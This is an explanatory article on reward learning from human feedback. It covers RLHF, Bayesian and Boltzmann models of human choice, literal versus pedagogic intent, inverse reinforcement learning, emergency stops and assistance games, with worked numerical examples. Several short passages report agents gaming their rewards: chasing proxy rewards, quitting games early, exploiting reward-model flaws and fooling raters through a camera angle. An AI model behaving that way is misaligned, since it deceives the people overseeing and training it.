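# How the intent behind human feedback changes what a reward learner should infer

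## Reward functions, human feedback and the intent behind it

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine uses what people say and do to infer what they want. This human feedback includes ratings, instructions, demonstrations and remarks about what matters, as well as ordinary behaviour that nobody meant as feedback. Researchers first applied it mostly to robots and video games. It became widely known through chatbots, whose developers use it to shape the answers.

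The same act can carry different information depending on why the person did it. Someone who tidies a room to show a robot how it should look may take care over details they would normally skip. The learner, here the robot, sees only the tidying. It needs some assumption about the person's motive to draw any conclusion, and researchers disagree about which assumption to build in.

### Rewards, policies and trajectories

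A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each combination of situation and action according to how good it is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, the two actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

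The thermostat's policy is its rule for choosing actions, for instance "on below 70, off otherwise". Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of situations and actions, such as 65 degrees and on, 67 and on, 69 and on, 71 and off. The rewards along that trajectory are 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 2, though many systems give later rewards slightly less weight. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy whose trajectories have the highest total reward on average. Reward learning instead starts from human behaviour and infers the reward function behind it.

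A thermostat's reward function fits on one line. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is much harder to write one for a household robot or a car in a busy city. Designers tend to reward something that usually accompanies success, and the machine then collects the reward without succeeding. The survey mentions agents that chased intermediate rewards and never reached the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Similar behavior in a care robot could injure someone.

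A person could instead score every action as it happens, but this takes too much human effort, the machine has to wait for each score, and people struggle to score consistently. So designers collect feedback that is easier to give and then fit a reward function to it. For language models, they usually ask people to compare two answers. Tone, politeness and creativity have no single correct version that an annotator could write down, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

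Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns such judgements into behaviour. Lambert's textbook sets out three steps for a language model:

1. Developers train the model to follow instructions by having it imitate good answers.
2. They ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to the choices. This is a second network that gives any answer a score.
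3. They use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the model of step 1.

In the terms used above, the prompt is the situation and the whole answer is a single action, so a trajectory usually has only one step. In robotics and games, trajectories are longer, and training typically alternates between collecting feedback and improving the policy. Step 3 includes a penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that optimises it hard enough will exploit its flaws. Raters can also be misled. In one control task that Kaufmann and colleagues mention, the agent learned behaviour that looked good only from the raters' camera angle. RLHF is now one part of what developers call post-training, alongside newer methods such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

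### From an observation to a belief

People give inconsistent feedback and disagree with one another. In two language-model projects that Kaufmann and colleagues cite, people who compared the same texts agreed only about 73% of the time. A single piece of feedback is therefore rarely enough to determine what someone wants.

Reward learners commonly use Bayesian updating. The learner starts with a probability for each reward function it considers possible. When it observes a person's behaviour, it multiplies each probability by the chance that the person would have behaved that way if that reward function were the true one. Then it rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

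*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a household robot that finds the shoes at the front door neatly lined up. To add numbers to this example, suppose the robot starts with a 50% belief that its owner cares about a tidy hall. An owner who cares would leave the shoes lined up 90% of the time, and one who doesn't would do so 30% of the time. Multiplying each of these probabilities by 50% gives 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to a 75% belief that the owner cares.

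The 90% and the 30% are invented, of course. A working learner needs a rule that produces such figures for any reward function, and the usual rule is the Boltzmann choice model. It assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value to them:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here c is the option the person chose, and r(c) is its value under the reward function r. The sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set, which contains the options the learner assumes the person was choosing among. If an option is not a trajectory, such as a spoken sentence or a press of the off switch, a grounding function first maps it to the trajectories it stands for.

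The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the robot asks whether to dust before or after vacuuming, and one order is worth 1 point more to the owner than the other. She picks the better order 88% of the time with β = 2, more than 99% of the time with β = 5, and half the time with β = 0. β also determines how much the robot learns from her answer. If the robot initially considers both orders equally likely to be the one she prefers, one answer makes it 88% confident in the order she picked when β = 2, but leaves it at 50% when β = 0.

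With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which developers fit to comparisons in step 2 of RLHF. The model uses only the difference between the two values, so, as Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons can reveal relative rewards but never their absolute level, because adding 10 points to every reward leaves every prediction the same. Comparisons alone also can't separate β from the scale of the rewards, since doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. The standard version sets β to 1.

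Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by deriving it as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes the least, for a person whose choices are on average within a fixed margin of the best. So it describes people who know what they want but sometimes fail to choose it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), one of the recent papers that still rely on the formula, uses it to represent an inability to optimise the reward and says explicitly that it is not in itself a model of learning or exploration. It does not describe an owner who tries both cleaning orders to find out which she likes.

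The formula also doesn't account for an owner who picks an action because of what the robot will conclude from it. When the option c is an action, r(c) is the action's value to her apart from anything it teaches the robot, and no other term covers its value as teaching. Whether this omission matters depends on what people are trying to do when they give feedback.

### Four kinds of intent

Kaufmann and colleagues classify feedback by six attributes, one of which is intent. They call three of their four intents (evaluative, instructive and descriptive) pedagogical, because the person aims to teach a reward function. With the fourth, literal intent, the person tries to optimise the reward function directly, and the learner picks up information as a by-product. They take the distinction between literal and pedagogic from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), which examines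 what happens when a learner mistakes one for the other.

One robot and one oak table are enough to show all four. The robot has just wiped the table with kitchen spray.

- The owner opens an app and gives the job two stars out of five. This is evaluative feedback, a judgement of how good some behaviour was.
- She says "do it again with the wood cleaner". This is instructive feedback, because it says what to do. Taking the cloth and showing the robot how would be instructive too.
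- She says "oiled wood should never get that spray". This is descriptive feedback: it states which outcomes or features are good or bad, and it applies to shelves the robot has yet to clean.
- She says nothing, waits until the robot has gone off to charge, and wipes the table again with the wood cleaner because she wants it looked after. If the robot's camera is still on, this is literal feedback.

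Wiping appears twice in that list, once as a lesson for the robot and once as housework. She uses the same cloth and bottle both times, but when she wipes to teach the robot, she may slow down, hold the bottle's label up to the camera, or wipe a corner that was already clean.

Intent is easy to confuse with explicitness. Feedback is explicit if the person acts in order to give feedback, and implicit if it is a side effect of acting for another purpose. In the survey, the two distinctions nearly match. Explicit feedback is evaluative, instructive or descriptive, while implicit feedback is "generally literal". For example, facial reactions and emergency stops count as both implicit and literal.

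Feedback that looks implicit can still be shaped by a wish to teach. The owner might line up the shoes while she knows the robot is watching. She wants the shoes straight, so the act has a purpose of its own and looks implicit. But if she also takes extra care so that the robot will notice, her wish to teach has shaped what it sees. The robot can't tell whether that happened just from knowing that the information came from ordinary housework.

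*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives a second classification, which treats intent and explicitness as separate dimensions from the start. It also defines "explicit" differently. Feedback is explicit if a machine can read its value directly, as with a button or slider, and implicit if it needs interpretation, as with gestures and speech, however deliberate they are. The spoken complaint "I was not satisfied" is therefore both evaluative and implicit.

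Metz and colleagues, like the survey, list evaluate, instruct and describe as intents, but they have "none" where the survey has "literal". The two categories overlap a good deal. In Metz and colleagues' list, "none" includes an owner who grimaces at a badly cleaned surface and one who cleans up after the robot without a clear intention to teach it. But the labels support different inferences. "Literal" implies that the person was pursuing a goal, which the Boltzmann model requires. "None" implies only that the person wasn't trying to communicate, and it covers gaze and brain signals, which people don't select from a set of options to achieve a goal.

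To learn from facial reactions, a learner needs some other link between signal and reward. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers built such a link by giving people an incentive to want a known outcome and training a system to map their reactions to reward. The survey still classifies facial reactions as "literal", which seems to stretch its own definition, since a grimace does not advance the task.

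The label on a piece of feedback also doesn't determine how developers will interpret it. The survey classes comparisons as evaluative, and therefore pedagogic, but the Bradley–Terry model treats the rater as someone who tends to pick the better answer without considering what the learner will infer from the choice.

### The grass and the pavement

Milli and Dragan illustrate the problem with a short walk. A person can reach her destination by two equally long paths, one over grass and one over pavement. A learner that observes her walk is given that pavement is always fine to walk on, but has to infer whether grass is. Only the status of the grass can make one path better than the other.

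She takes the pavement, which fits both reward functions. We would expect this if the grass is off limits, but she might also do it if the grass is fine, since someone who only wants to get across has no reason to prefer either path. Her choice is still some evidence that the grass is off limits, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often a person free to use the grass would keep to the pavement.

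That frequency depends on her intent. If she knows the learner is watching and wants to teach it that the grass is fine to walk on, she should walk on the grass, because walking on the pavement wouldn't show that. So when a teacher stays on the pavement, it is strong evidence that the grass is off limits. The same walk is much weaker evidence when the person is just going to lunch. A learner will infer too much if it mistakes someone going to lunch for a teacher, and too little if it mistakes a teacher for someone going to lunch.

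Researchers have proposed three ways to interpret human feedback. On the literal view, the learner treats whatever the person did as an approximately optimal choice under the true reward function, whether or not she meant to communicate. Jeon and colleagues extend this view to almost every type of feedback. On the pedagogic view, which Milli and Dragan tested, the learner assumes that she chose her behaviour to inform it, and works out what a teacher would have done under each possible reward function. On the third view, represented by the framework of Metz and colleagues, the learner first identifies the type of message, such as a rating, an instruction or a description, and then uses a rule specific to that type to extract information about the reward function.

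## Literal feedback: behaviour that serves the person's own goal

People do most things around a machine for their own purposes, not to communicate with it. They drive to work, put the milk back in the fridge and wipe down the table. A learner that can use this behaviour has far more evidence than one that has to ask questions, and people don't have to do anything extra to provide it. Under the literal view, the learner also doesn't have to work out who is trying to teach it, and Milli and Dragan found this the more robust assumption when the learner may be wrong about people's intent.

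### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning, the best-established method of this kind, infers a reward function from the trajectories people follow as they pursue their own goals. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. It suits a self-driving car that watches human drivers, since the drivers want to get home safely and have no interest in what the car learns.

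Early algorithms required the reward function to score the person's trajectory at least as high as every other trajectory she could have taken. This rules out some reward functions but leaves many, including one that is zero everywhere, under which all trajectories tie for best. Bayesian versions, which use the Boltzmann choice model, handle this case better. Under that model, drivers would steer at random if nothing mattered to them, so a thousand cars that all keep to their lanes are strong evidence that lanes matter.

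However many drivers the car watches, it may not be able to tell whether one who brakes late enjoys braking late or is bad at judging distances. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that what a person wants and how she turns her wants into actions generally can't both be inferred from her behaviour alone (reviewed in Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025, *Supervised Reward Inference*). A learner therefore has to get its account of how people act from another source. The literal view assumes that people do roughly what best serves their own goals.

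Kaufmann and colleagues also list some practical limits. The method needs people who can do the task well, and it struggles to outperform them. People often behave in ways they wouldn't want a machine to copy. For example, someone who drives fast might want a cautious robot taxi.

### One recipe for many kinds of behaviour

Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to acts that look nothing like a demonstration. They call behaviour a reward-rational choice if a learner can treat it as approximately the best choice from a set of options. For each kind of behaviour, the designer must specify the choice set and the grounding function. The Boltzmann formula then gives the likelihood. If an option stands for several trajectories, the learner uses their average reward. Four examples show how much the choice set and grounding function can vary.

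| What the person does | Choice set | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out a task | Every trajectory she could have taken | That trajectory |
| Pushes a robot arm aside | Every push she could have given | The arm's planned path, bent to fit the push |
| Presses a stop button | Press it, or do nothing | The robot standing still from then on, or carrying on |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | An even mix of the human trajectories that end in that state |

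A woman shoves a robot arm away from her laptop, moving the arm a few centimetres at one moment. The grounding function keeps the start and end of the arm's planned path fixed and bends the rest smoothly so that it passes through the new point. The learner infers that she probably prefers the bent path to the planned one and to the paths that other shoves would have produced. The robot can then keep its arm away from the laptop on later jobs too.

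Because the learner treats every act as a statement about trajectories, it can combine different kinds. If each act depends on the reward function but not on the other acts, the learner multiplies their likelihoods. Jeon and colleagues illustrated this with a robot arm that had to trade off efficiency, distance from a person and distance from a table. They began with a hand-written reward function that worked in two training environments. Many other weightings fitted it equally well, and some of those took the arm too close to the person in new environments. After one corrected trajectory and one comparison, every remaining weighting produced the right path in all four environments. The feedback in this illustration was derived from a known reward function, so the result shows that the arithmetic works but not how well the method would do with real users.

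When nobody writes down the choice set, the learner can compare the woman's route to her kitchen with every other route without having to list them for her. But it may get the set wrong. If a door was locked and the learner's set includes routes through it, the learner will infer that she prefers the longer route.

### The argument for the Boltzmann model

Jeon and colleagues justify the formula's exponential form with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. They assume that a person's choices fall short of the best option by an average amount ε, and pick the maximum-entropy (most spread-out) distribution with that average shortfall. By a standard result, this distribution follows the Boltzmann formula, with exactly one value of β for each ε.

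Each value of β corresponds to an average loss in the owner's choice between two cleaning orders, one worth 1 point more than the other. With β = 2, she picks the better order 88% of the time, so she loses 0.12 points per choice on average. If she loses 0.5 points on average, she is choosing at random and β is 0. If she loses more than that, she tends to pick the worse order and β is negative.

The argument justifies using the Boltzmann formula only when a designer knows nothing about a person's mistakes except their average loss. It isn't evidence that people make mistakes in this way, and researchers know a good deal about how they do. Schwarzer and colleagues cite work on people who discount the future inconsistently, plan only a short way ahead or hold false beliefs. These errors push choices in a particular direction, whereas Boltzmann errors depend only on how much each option is worth.

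The value of β that matches a given ε depends on the stakes. If the better cleaning order were worth 10 points more than the other, an average loss of 0.12 would correspond to a β of about 0.44 instead of 2. A learner that keeps β at 2 for both decisions therefore does not model a person with the same ε in each. In practice, the formula is useful mostly because it is simple and easy to combine across kinds of behaviour.

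### What a walk on the pavement proves

The walker who can cross by grass or by pavement makes a good test case, because the literal calculation is short. If grass is allowed, Milli and Dragan assume that a literal person takes either path half the time. If it is forbidden, she always takes the pavement. Suppose the learner starts with a 50% belief that grass is forbidden and then sees her on the pavement:

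P(forbidden | pavement) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

If she had walked on the grass, the learner would be certain that grass is allowed. Both conclusions weaken slightly if the learner allows for mistakes. If she loses 2 points for stepping on forbidden grass and β is 1, she keeps off it only 88% of the time, and seeing her on the pavement raises the learner's belief that grass is forbidden to 64%.

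A belief of two thirds is weak, but repeated choices can strengthen it. If she made five separate choices and took the pavement each time, the belief would rise to 97%. By-products look most attractive here, since a camera could record five walks in a week. But the calculation assumes that she chose afresh each time. If she picked the pavement on Monday for no particular reason and then stuck to it out of habit, the other four walks add almost no evidence.

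The result also depends on the two paths being equally long. Suppose she always takes the shortest path she is allowed to. If the pavement is shorter, she will take it whether or not grass is forbidden, so the learner's belief stays at 50%. If the grass is shorter, she will take the pavement only if grass is forbidden, so the learner can be certain that it is. How much the learner can infer from her walk therefore depends on what she gave up by taking it.

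Someone walking to lunch picks the path that gets her there, so feedback that is a by-product of behaviour tends to concentrate on whatever the person happens to need. To interpret it, the learner must know which options were open to her, how much time and effort each would have taken, and whether she was paying attention, since she can't have chosen between options she didn't notice. Her attention matters most when she does nothing. An owner who lets a robot carry on may be satisfied, on the phone, or out of the house. Chatbot developers face the same difficulty when a user leaves without comment.

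### The emergency stop

A robot vacuum is heading for some papers on the floor. Its owner's choice set has two options, pressing the stop button and doing nothing. Jeon and colleagues ground doing nothing in the path the robot was about to take, and pressing stop in the path up to the press, followed by standing still for the remaining time. A press therefore suggests that she would rather have the robot stand still than continue.

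Suppose carrying on is worth +2 to her if the papers are rubbish and −2 if they are her tax return. Stopping is worth 0, and β is 1. If she is watching, the formula gives an 88% chance that she leaves the robot alone in the first case and a 12% chance in the second. If she doesn't press the button, the odds that the papers are rubbish rise by a factor of 0.88 / 0.12, or about 7.4. A learner that began at 50% would now be 88% confident that they are rubbish.

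Now suppose that she watches only half the time. When she isn't watching she never presses the button, whatever the papers are. The factor becomes:

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 1.7

Inattention weakens the evidence from silence, so the learner's confidence should be only 63%. A press is as informative as before, because she now presses half as often in both cases and the ratio between the two rates is still 7.4, this time in favour of the tax return.

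The error grows with repetition. After three silent runs, a learner that assumes constant attention will be 99.8% sure that the owner approves. If she watches each run independently with probability one half, the learner should be only 83% sure. If she is either at home for all three runs or out for all three, the three silences shift the odds by a factor of only 1.7, the same as one silence.

Effort also makes silence weaker evidence. If she has to get off the sofa to reach the button, and getting up lowers her reward by 1 point, silence shifts the odds by a factor of about 3.5 instead of 7.4, even if she watches constantly. A press now shifts them by a factor of about 15, because she wouldn't have got up without a good reason.

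Jeon and colleagues point out that a person's choice of feedback type, which they call a meta-choice, can give the learner extra information. Someone who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it by hand or tell it what to do. If she could have done either, the learner can infer that stopping the robot was the more suitable response. This inference requires the learner to know that she had those alternatives and thought of them, which is a strong assumption if she pressed the button in a panic.

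Pressing an emergency stop doesn't show what the robot should have done instead or which part of its planned path was the problem. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore class emergency stops as a supplement to other feedback, too sparse to train a reward model alone. They cite a robot that learned to navigate from such stops, but navigation may be an unusually favourable case, since a stop near an obstacle has a fairly obvious cause.

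### What a room reveals about the people who live in it

A learner that arrives after everyone has left can still use their literal behaviour. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) start from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In their example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The vase is intact, although she has been walking about the room for some time. If she didn't care about vases, she might well have broken it by now.

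Their algorithm makes this inference by simulating the past. For a candidate reward function r, it considers every trajectory τ that Alice could have followed and adds up the probabilities of those that end in the room's present state, s:

P(s | r) = Σ P(τ | r)

It then adjusts the reward function to make the present state more probable, and repeats the process. The robot ends up with an estimate of what Alice cares about, which it adds to the task she gave it.

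Shah and colleagues compared this method with three simpler robots in small grid worlds. The first robot did only the stated task. The second was also penalised for any change to the features of the room. The third was instead penalised for making other states harder to reach, such as by breaking something that couldn't be mended.

| Environment | Stated task only | Penalty for change | Penalty for closing off states | Inference from the room |
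|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Vase, plus a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the task says so | Succeeds | Only with a weak penalty | Only with a weak penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, but the task omits it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
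| Vase far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the toy train example, the robot with a penalty for change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in the same place. By contrast, Shah and colleagues' algorithm found that no particular train position helped to explain the state of the room, so it gave train positions no weight. In the apple world, the robot had no task. It saw two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples there, and picked more.

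The far-away vase shows a weakness of all by-products. Alice's shortest route never went near it, so she didn't need to avoid it. The unbroken vase therefore gave the robot almost no information about what she wanted, and the robot walked straight through it. This failure depended on the robot knowing where Alice had started. When Shah and colleagues instead gave it a uniform distribution over all possible starting points, the robot considered routes on which she might have broken the vase, and it avoided that vase too.

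The robot also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been at work. If the estimate is too short, she could have been pursuing almost any goal, so the robot learns little. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to leave alone, since a vase that has survived for longer is better evidence that Alice took care not to break it. But the robot underestimates her positive goals, because collecting only two apples in a hundred steps would suggest that she didn't want apples very much. Some inferences were odd even with the correct settings. In the battery world, the robot saw that one battery had gone and the train was running, and it inferred, among other things, that Alice disliked batteries.

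No people took part in these tests. Shah and colleagues designed the worlds to show the method's properties, and gave the algorithm each world's rules and a list of features that might matter. Without the rules, it could hardly tell which parts of a room somebody had arranged. The researchers also note that people want some things that they did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the air. A robot that looks for traces of human effort would miss that preference.

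*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) describes a robot that has to put new objects on the surfaces of someone's home without asking where they belong. It decides based on the objects already in place and, if available, earlier observations of the user arranging things. The earlier observations help because the robot can't tell from a single snapshot whether the owner put a mug on the shelf or just hadn't moved it yet.

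An arrangement may also reflect several motives at once. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) divide the reasons for placing an object into four: it fits the space, it is easy to reach, it sits with related things, or people would expect to find it there. They built these reasons into a robot's planner, which used participants' preferences to produce arrangements close to the participants' own. A kettle beside the sink satisfies all four, so a robot can't infer from its position alone which one to follow in a different kitchen.

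*Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) uses a language model to resolve this kind of ambiguity. The model receives the current task, a list of possible preferences, and examples of the user's past behaviour, which may reflect several preferences. It must pick the one that matters for the current task. The designer no longer has to write a choice set and likelihood by hand, but still has to supply the list of preferences and can no longer see how strongly each example counted.

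### Facial reactions

People scowl at robot vacuums without effort and usually without meaning to communicate with them. A learner that could interpret these scowls would have a steady supply of evidence, but facial expressions have no fixed meaning. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that a smile can signal satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and that a reaction may come before or after the event that caused it.

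The researchers dealt with this by making people want something whose value was already known. Seventeen participants watched a simulated taxi move around a grid. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay rose and fell with the taxi's earnings. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research, so nobody had been asked to teach. A neural network then learned to predict the points from a short window of facial movements and head poses, including some from just after each event.

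Before training the model, the six authors tried the task themselves. Each watched recordings of the participants, with the objects disguised, and ranked the three kinds of event by value. Five of the six did better than chance on average, but only one person's result was still significant after correcting for multiple tests. Cui and colleagues take that person's success as a sign that the information is in the faces. It also suggests that the information is hard to extract, even for experts who know what they are looking for.

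The network ranked the events significantly better than chance on recordings held back from training. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi updated its beliefs from their reactions as it drove. It earned more than a random policy in nine sessions, and in seven it ended by giving the highest probability to a ranking that leads to the best behaviour. The network did not take the taxi's situation or actions as input, so Cui and colleagues could also apply it to a robot sorting cans for recycling. Its scores for eight robot trajectories, averaged over participants, gave a ranking that correlated with the true one at 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give.

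These results are modest, and they were compared only with chance, which is a low bar. The setting also removed the main problem with the emergency stop, because participants had nothing to do but watch and had money at stake in what they saw. At home, someone may be frowning at her phone, and Cui and colleagues say that a practical system would first have to work out whether a reaction concerns the robot.

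*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) applies the idea to brain signals. A decoder turns neural responses into continuous reward for a simulated robot arm, which has to pick up and place an object without hitting obstacles. The arm learned significantly more than it did with only sparse rewards, and about as much as it did with a detailed hand-written reward function. Brain signals are even less like deliberate teaching than facial expressions are, but they would be no easier to collect in most homes.

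A grimace fits awkwardly under the "literal" label that Kaufmann and colleagues give it, because it doesn't serve the person's own goal as moving papers out of the vacuum's way does. Reward-rational choice also requires a choice set and a grounding function, and a designer would struggle to specify either for a grimace. The choice set would have to contain the other faces the person could have pulled, and the grounding function would have to map each face to a trajectory. The designer could ground a grimace in "anything but this", but that would treat it as a thumbs-down, which is an evaluation.

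Some psychologists whom Cui and colleagues cite think that people use expressions to influence others. On that account, a grimace serves the goal of affecting whoever sees it, which would place it closer to communication than to housework. If a grimace is a reflex, it serves no goal, and the category "none" used by Metz and colleagues fits it better. Neither account supports using the Boltzmann formula.

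Cui and colleagues measured the link between reaction and reward instead of deriving it from an assumption about choice, so they didn't need the formula. Schwarzer and colleagues generalise this approach to any behaviour that indicates a goal, including clumsy attempts and deliberate gestures. On tasks with known rewards, they train one network to summarise a person's trajectories and another to predict the reward of any situation from that summary. They prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, the predictions become as good as the behaviour allows. In simulated robot tasks, the method recovered rewards even from very poor demonstrations.

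The method requires examples of behaviour with known rewards, which are easy to get when an experimenter pays people by the point but much harder to get in a kitchen. The proof also assumes that people behave the same way in use as they did in training. Cui and colleagues describe one way this assumption could fail, in which a person discovers that a robot adapts to her facial expressions and starts making them on purpose.

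## Pedagogic feedback: behaviour chosen to inform the learner

A person may scowl at a robot deliberately, not just as a reaction, so that the robot will infer that it should change course. On the pedagogic view, people have a selfish reason to behave this way around learning machines, because a robot that is going to work for them will serve them better if it has learned what they want.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to make coffee. Making a cup as efficiently as possible while the robot watches is an inefficient way to teach it. The person would do better to explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and tell it what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she is only trying to get her coffee, so it can't account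 for her detour to show the robot the spare coffee.

### A game with one reward function

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the situation as a game between a human and a robot, which later papers usually call an assistance game. The game starts with a random draw from the possible reward functions. Both players know the probability of each one, but only the human sees the result. In each round, both players see the situation, each choose an action and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the highest expected total reward.

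The robot's objective is to maximize the human's reward, so a robot that sees its owner reach for coffee every morning should try to get coffee for her, not for itself. The robot has a reason to learn what she wants, because it can't serve her well otherwise, and she has a reason to teach it, because she loses out whenever it works on the wrong thing. The designer doesn't need to add a bonus for learning or teaching.

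Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how this changes her behaviour with a small example. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and the robot doesn't know it. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, while one of each is worth 1.00. If she makes two staples, a robot that interprets her choice literally infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's turn.

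A literal person would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. In the best solution, the person does so whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). So even when a robot expects a person to act literally, acting literally isn't the best way to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption that they are just doing the task well.

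They also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random sets of reward weights. A literal demonstrator tended to go straight to the most valuable place and stay there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator that chose its route to inform the robot also visited other valuable places, and the robot then lost less reward when it acted alone. Both demonstrators were algorithms, so the result shows that teaching helps the robot, but separate experiments are needed to find out whether people teach this way.

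The robot did best when it expected the teacher to be moderately reliable. It learned nothing if it expected her to behave randomly. If it expected perfect behaviour, many reward functions predicted the same route, so the teacher couldn't show the robot which one was hers.

### The recursion, and the grass again

The office worker adapts to the robot, but the robot still assumes that she is working only for herself. If it knew that she was teaching, it could draw stronger conclusions. Milli and Dragan set out the reasoning in four steps:

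1. The literal person acts on the reward function alone.
2. The literal learner infers the reward function, assuming that she does so.
3. The pedagogic person chooses behaviour that would lead the literal learner to the right answer.
4. The pedagogic learner infers the reward function, assuming that she chose her behaviour in that way.

The steps can continue, with a person who teaches the pedagogic learner and a learner that expects this. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017) formalises the idea as cooperative inference, in which the teacher's choice of examples depends on what the learner will infer and the learner's inference depends on how the teacher chooses. If all reward functions and behaviours start out equally likely, two equations describe each round k:

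Learner: L_k(r | d) ∝ P_k(d | r)

Teacher: P_k+1(d | r) ∝ L_k(r | d)

Here d is the behaviour and r is the reward function. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The first equation is ordinary Bayesian updating. In the second, the teacher favours behaviour that leads the learner to assign high probability to the true reward function.

We can apply the equations to the walker who can cross by grass or pavement. As described earlier, a literal learner that sees her on the pavement assigns probability 2/3 to grass being forbidden. If it sees her on the grass, it is certain that grass is allowed.

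Now suppose that grass is allowed and she wants the learner to know. Walking on the grass would give the literal learner a belief of 1 in the truth, and walking on the pavement would give it a belief of only 1/3. She weights the two paths accordingly:

P(takes the grass | allowed) = 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4

If grass is forbidden, she still always takes the pavement, since walking on the grass would convince the learner of the opposite. A pedagogic learner that sees her on the pavement compares a probability of 1 with a probability of 1/4:

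P(forbidden | pavement) = 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 4/5

In the next round, the teacher takes the grass 5/6 of the time when it is allowed, and the learner's belief that it is forbidden, after seeing her on the pavement, rises to 6/7. This belief keeps rising with each round but passes 99% only after 49 rounds of teaching. In the limit, the teacher always takes the grass when it is allowed and the pavement when it is forbidden, so the learner can tell which is true from her path. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) shows that Sinkhorn scaling leads to the solution from any starting probabilities. In the grass example, this means writing the probabilities in a table, rescaling each row to add up to 1, then each column, and repeating.

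If the two reward functions start out equally likely, a learner that picks the more probable one is right 75% of the time when it watches a literal person and 87.5% of the time when it watches the teacher from the first round. Literal and pedagogic learners would make the same guesses here, so the whole improvement comes from how the teacher walks. The pedagogic learner gains only a more accurate idea of how confident to be, which can still change what it does if it has other evidence to weigh against her behaviour.

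How sure the learner should be also depends on how strongly she teaches. Milli and Dragan note that researchers more often make the probability of the teacher's choice proportional to the exponential of the learner's belief. In that version, a learner that sees her on the pavement should be 66% sure that grass is forbidden. Multiplying the belief by 5 inside the exponential models a more determined teacher and raises this to 97%. A designer has to choose the multiplier or estimate it from data, as with β in the Boltzmann model.

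### Teaching while getting the job done

The teacher in these equations cares only about what the learner believes. A cook who needs a robot's help wants dinner, and teaches only as far as this gets her a better one. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, adapt the Boltzmann model to her:

P(a | r) ∝ exp(β · Q(a, b, r))

Q is the total reward the team can expect if she takes action a when the robot's belief is b and the true reward function is r. It includes the immediate value of her action and, unlike the ordinary formula, the action's value as teaching, which is how much better or worse the robot's help will be because of what it learned.

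The robot uses these probabilities to update its belief, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because Q and the robot's correct update depend on each other, Fisac and colleagues look for a pair of mutually consistent policies. They call this pair a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, where "pragmatic" describes a learner that expects to be taught. They find it by working backwards from the end of the task.

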